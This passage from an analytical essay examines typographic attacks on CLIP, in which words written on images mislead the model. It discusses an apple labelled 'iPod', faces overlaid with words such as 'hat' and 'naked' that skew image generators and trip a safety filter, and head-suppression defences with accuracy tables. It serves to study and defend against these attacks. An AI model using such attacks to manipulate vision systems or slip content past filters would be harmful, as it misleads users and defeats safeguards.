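Suppose $\alpha_T$ is 0.0001, and consider the point where $\alpha_t$ reaches 0.01. The picture makes up 1% of the mixture's variance there, so the decoder has probably fixed little more than a rough layout. About 1% of the starting noise remains at this point if $\eta = 1$, 32% if $\eta = 0.5$, and 83% if $\eta = 0.2$. This estimate is crude, because the values of $\alpha$ are invented and the formula treats the network's noise estimates as exact. But it suggests that the unreported value of $\eta$ matters, since the starting noise could easily have determined the object at $\eta = 0.2$ but hardly at $\eta = 1$.

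Two more sets of pictures would have settled the question. In the first, the decoder would combine the labelled apple's embedding with random noise, so any apples would have to come from the embedding. In the second, it would combine a real iPod's embedding with the noise computed from the labelled apple, so any apples would have to come from the noise.

### What a decoder leaves out

The absence of iPods is weaker evidence about the embedding than the presence of apples. If the noise didn't supply the apple, the embedding must have, but a missing iPod may only mean that the decoder failed to draw something the embedding contained. The embedding did contain something related to iPods, because CLIP used it to assign "iPod" a probability of 99.98%. The decoder either drew that information as lettering or dropped it.

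Writing is one thing the decoder draws badly. When Ramesh and colleagues asked unCLIP for a sign that says "deep learning", it had trouble producing coherent text. They thought the CLIP embedding might not record spelling precisely. They also blamed the way the model receives captions, in chunks of several letters, because it then has to learn from training images how each chunk looks when written out. But Materzyńska and colleagues had matched photographs containing nonsense strings to pictures of the same strings more than 95% of the time. A nonsense string has no meaning, so the embedding must record something about its letters. They used a different CLIP model, and picking one string out of about 20,000 doesn't require every letter. Still, at least part of the trouble probably lies outside the embedding. The decoder's first picture is only 64 pixels wide, which leaves about 21 pixels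 for a word that spans a third of it.

An iPod is much easier to draw than a legible word, so the decoder's lack of skill is not a very convincing explanation for the missing iPods. A more interesting limit is that the embedding may not explicitly bind properties to objects, as Ramesh and colleagues suspected. unCLIP did worse than GLIDE, the generator its decoder is based on, when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. Ramesh and colleagues also show three pictures that the decoder reconstructed badly. It mixed up the colours of two objects in two of them, and didn't reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes in the third.

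The embedding of the labelled apple may have the same weakness. It may represent "apple", "iPod" and "writing" without representing that "iPod" is only the word on the note. Shah would then be right that the embedding retains the apple, but wrong that CLIP has an equivalent of "an apple with a note saying 'iPod'".

The test with longer captions in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* can't rule out that the embedding merely mixes "cat" and "dog". For an image of a cat with "dog" written on it, the correct caption mentioned both a cat and a dog, while the rival caption that described writing mentioned only a dog, so a mixed embedding would also match the correct caption better. A caption describing a dog with "cat" written on it would be a harder rival, because it uses the same words in different roles.

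One can reply that the missing iPods are still evidence. If the embedding were just a mixture of "apple" and "iPod", we would expect the decoder to draw an iPod occasionally, perhaps next to the apple or merged with it. If it really never did so over many samples, the embedding probably distinguishes the written word "iPod" from an actual iPod, even if it binds colours and sizes to objects badly.

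### Words that turn into objects

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), the group behind the caption test, also studied image generators in *Not Just Text*, and their results seem to contradict the apple experiment. They wrote words on 1,000 photographs of faces and gave the photographs to unCLIP and to three generators with IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets an existing generator use CLIP's representation of a picture. They measured how well the new pictures matched the written word using CLIP Score, which is based on the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the word. For "hat", unCLIP's average score rose from 17.23 with clean photographs to 23.82 with the word added. Scores for the three IP-Adapter models rose by 4.2 to 5.4 points.

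This measure is flawed because CLIP Score itself responds to written words. If a generator copies the word "hat" into its picture, the score goes up whether or not anyone in it is wearing a hat. Cheng and colleagues also ran a safety filter over the results, and it flagged 23.7% of unCLIP's pictures when the word was "naked" and 3.2% when it was "hat". However, that filter also relies on CLIP.

Their appendix contains better evidence. It gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far one collection of pictures differs from another, using an older image classifier in place of CLIP. Here it compares the generated pictures with the original clean photographs, so a higher value means a larger change. These are some of the results for unCLIP:

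| Word on the photographs | Rise in CLIP Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.87 |
| hat | 6.59 | 141.13 |
| glasses | 6.98 | 117.13 |
| flower | 4.73 | 92.17 |
| surprised | 0.95 | 83.25 |
| grimace | 0.81 | 75.00 |
| tired | 1.38 | 63.07 |

FID doesn't distinguish a drawn hat from the written word "hat", and any leftover writing would raise it. But every photograph had four copies of its word in the same size, so "surprised", which is three times as long as "hat", put more lettering on the picture. It still changed the results much less, which leftover lettering alone can't easily explain. A likelier explanation is that unCLIP drew hats and glasses, which alter a face more than a surprised look does. However, FID and CLIP Score don't always agree. With IP-Adapter on the generator SDXL, "hat" raised the CLIP Score by 4.23 points but the FID only from 48.56 to 57.28.

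Even if unCLIP did draw hats, the test differs from the apple experiment. A hat can be added to a face without replacing anything, whereas an iPod would have had to replace the apple or appear beside it. Using four copies of the word also made the attack stronger. With a single copy of "hat", the CLIP Score still reached 22.60, but the FID rose less than a third as much. The generators also received a text prompt asking for a faded analog photograph. Cheng and colleagues call their model "DALL-E 2 or UnCLIP" and cite Ramesh and colleagues, but they don't name the weights. If they used a reimplementation with another CLIP model and another decoder, it could behave differently from OpenAI's.

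It is also uncertain how the words affected the IP-Adapter pictures. Hufe and colleagues point out that such adapters can use the encoder's separate outputs for parts of the input picture as well as the embedding, which summarizes the whole, so a change in the generated pictures doesn't necessarily mean that the embedding changed. Cheng and colleagues did find almost no effect on Stable Diffusion 3 when it received the photograph through a network that compresses pixels, without CLIP's image encoder. This suggests that the words take effect through the encoder, although the two kinds of generator differ in other ways too. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that the closed systems GPT-4 and Dreamina were less affected, but that tells us little about CLIP.

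Wang and colleagues' mixture of a cat and a dog, which they decoded without a text prompt, is a closer parallel to the apple. That is only one picture, but together with the FID results it suggests that "never" applies to one apple and one decoder, and probably not to typographic attacks in general.

### How the word reaches the embedding

In most CLIP models of the transformer type, the image encoder adds one extra item to the squares of the picture, called the class token. The class token starts out the same for every picture, and the encoder turns its final state into the embedding. Everything that the embedding contains about a picture must therefore reach the class token through attention heads. Each head gives the class token and every square a weight $a_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes a vector $v_j$ for each of them. It then adds information based on the weighted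 average

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

to the class token.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues looked for the attention heads that bring in information about writing. They placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the squares fell on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the layers, had unusually high shares. Linear probes could identify the written word much better after these heads than before them. One head in the smallest model mostly did not attend to the squares when a photograph contained no writing. When it did attend to them in photographs that were thought to have no writing, the photographs often contained watermarks or copyright notices.

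Hufe and colleagues suppressed the heads one at a time, starting with the highest share. They removed each head's contribution to the class token, tested the model again, and kept the change if it helped with attacked pictures. They stopped before accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by one percentage point. In the smallest model, they suppressed 8 of 144 heads. These heads seem to be responsible for reading, because without them the model's accuracy on a word-recognition test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%.

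A comparison in the same paper helps separate the effect of reading the words from the effect of covering part of the object. One of the larger models, ViT-H, classified 83.74% of clean ImageNet-100 pictures correctly, but only 54.08% after the researchers added words. Blurring the words raised accuracy to 79.98%, even though the blurred patches still hid what was behind them. Covering the object therefore lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points, and the text itself caused most of the drop. Suppressing the heads raised accuracy to 75.34%, which recovered most of the loss.

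A head may attend to text without passing on anything about it. In July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore measured how much each square contributes to what a head passes on. They picked random directions $u$ in the head's output and calculated

$$a_j\,(v_j \cdot u - o \cdot u)$$

for each square. The result is positive if more attention to that square would strengthen the output in the direction $u$. Heads for which the positive values are concentrated on the text probably carry writing. The search covers only the last fifth of the layers and takes less than a minute per model.

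In November, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with features that they had trained a separate network to find in each head's output. They selected heads in two ways. The text attribution score resembles the July method. The Clarity Score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other. Pictures of mallards are alike, but pictures that activate a feature for writing may have nothing in common except the writing, so a low score points to a head that reads. In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues then gave the class token's attention entirely to itself, so that these heads passed on nothing from the picture. These are the average accuracies for five CLIP models:

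| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Dyslexify | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 80.5% |

The average drop on clean pictures was one point or less, though it was 3.3 points for the largest model with the Clarity Score. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that drop to 0.4 points.

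The choice of heads matters. Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each with as many heads as the Clarity Score had selected. On ImageNet pictures with added text, the average effect of suppressing a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Suppressing the selected heads produced gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points. In the largest model, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected one.

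### What suppression can't show

These experiments leave little doubt that the written word changes the embedding. When researchers suppress a few heads, the same picture gets a different embedding and often a different label. But the embedding can change without losing anything. Suppose that the encoder represents the apple as a vector $o$ and the note adds a vector $w$ at right angles to it, with $r$ times its length. The similarity of the embedding to any text that points in the direction of $o$ then falls by a factor of

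$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the similarity drops by 29%, which is easily enough for the wrong label to score highest. But the apple's component is still fully present, and removing the direction of $w$ recovers it.

The word might also displace some of the information about the apple. CLIP would then make the same mistake, and suppressing the heads could correct it just as well, because suppression blocks the word before the encoder finishes the embedding. The 82.4% therefore measures how well CLIP recognises objects when most of the writing is blocked. It doesn't show how much information about the apple was in the embedding that Ramesh and colleagues decoded, because the repaired encoder produces a new one.

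The way the heads are suppressed does favour Shah's explanation, because they pass on nothing from any part of the picture, including the object. When the model gets the object right again, the information must have come through the other heads, which were also active during the attack. So the encoder was probably collecting information about the object during the attack too, though later layers could still have lost it. Hufe and colleagues found that the layers between the attention layers, which process each token separately, tend to make both the object and the word harder for a probe to identify.

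On the Disentangling photographs, the best result with suppressed heads is almost 15 points higher than that of the Defense-Prefix, which has to use the attacked embeddings. Some of this gap may come from information that the word destroyed, but some may only reflect the limits of the prefix.
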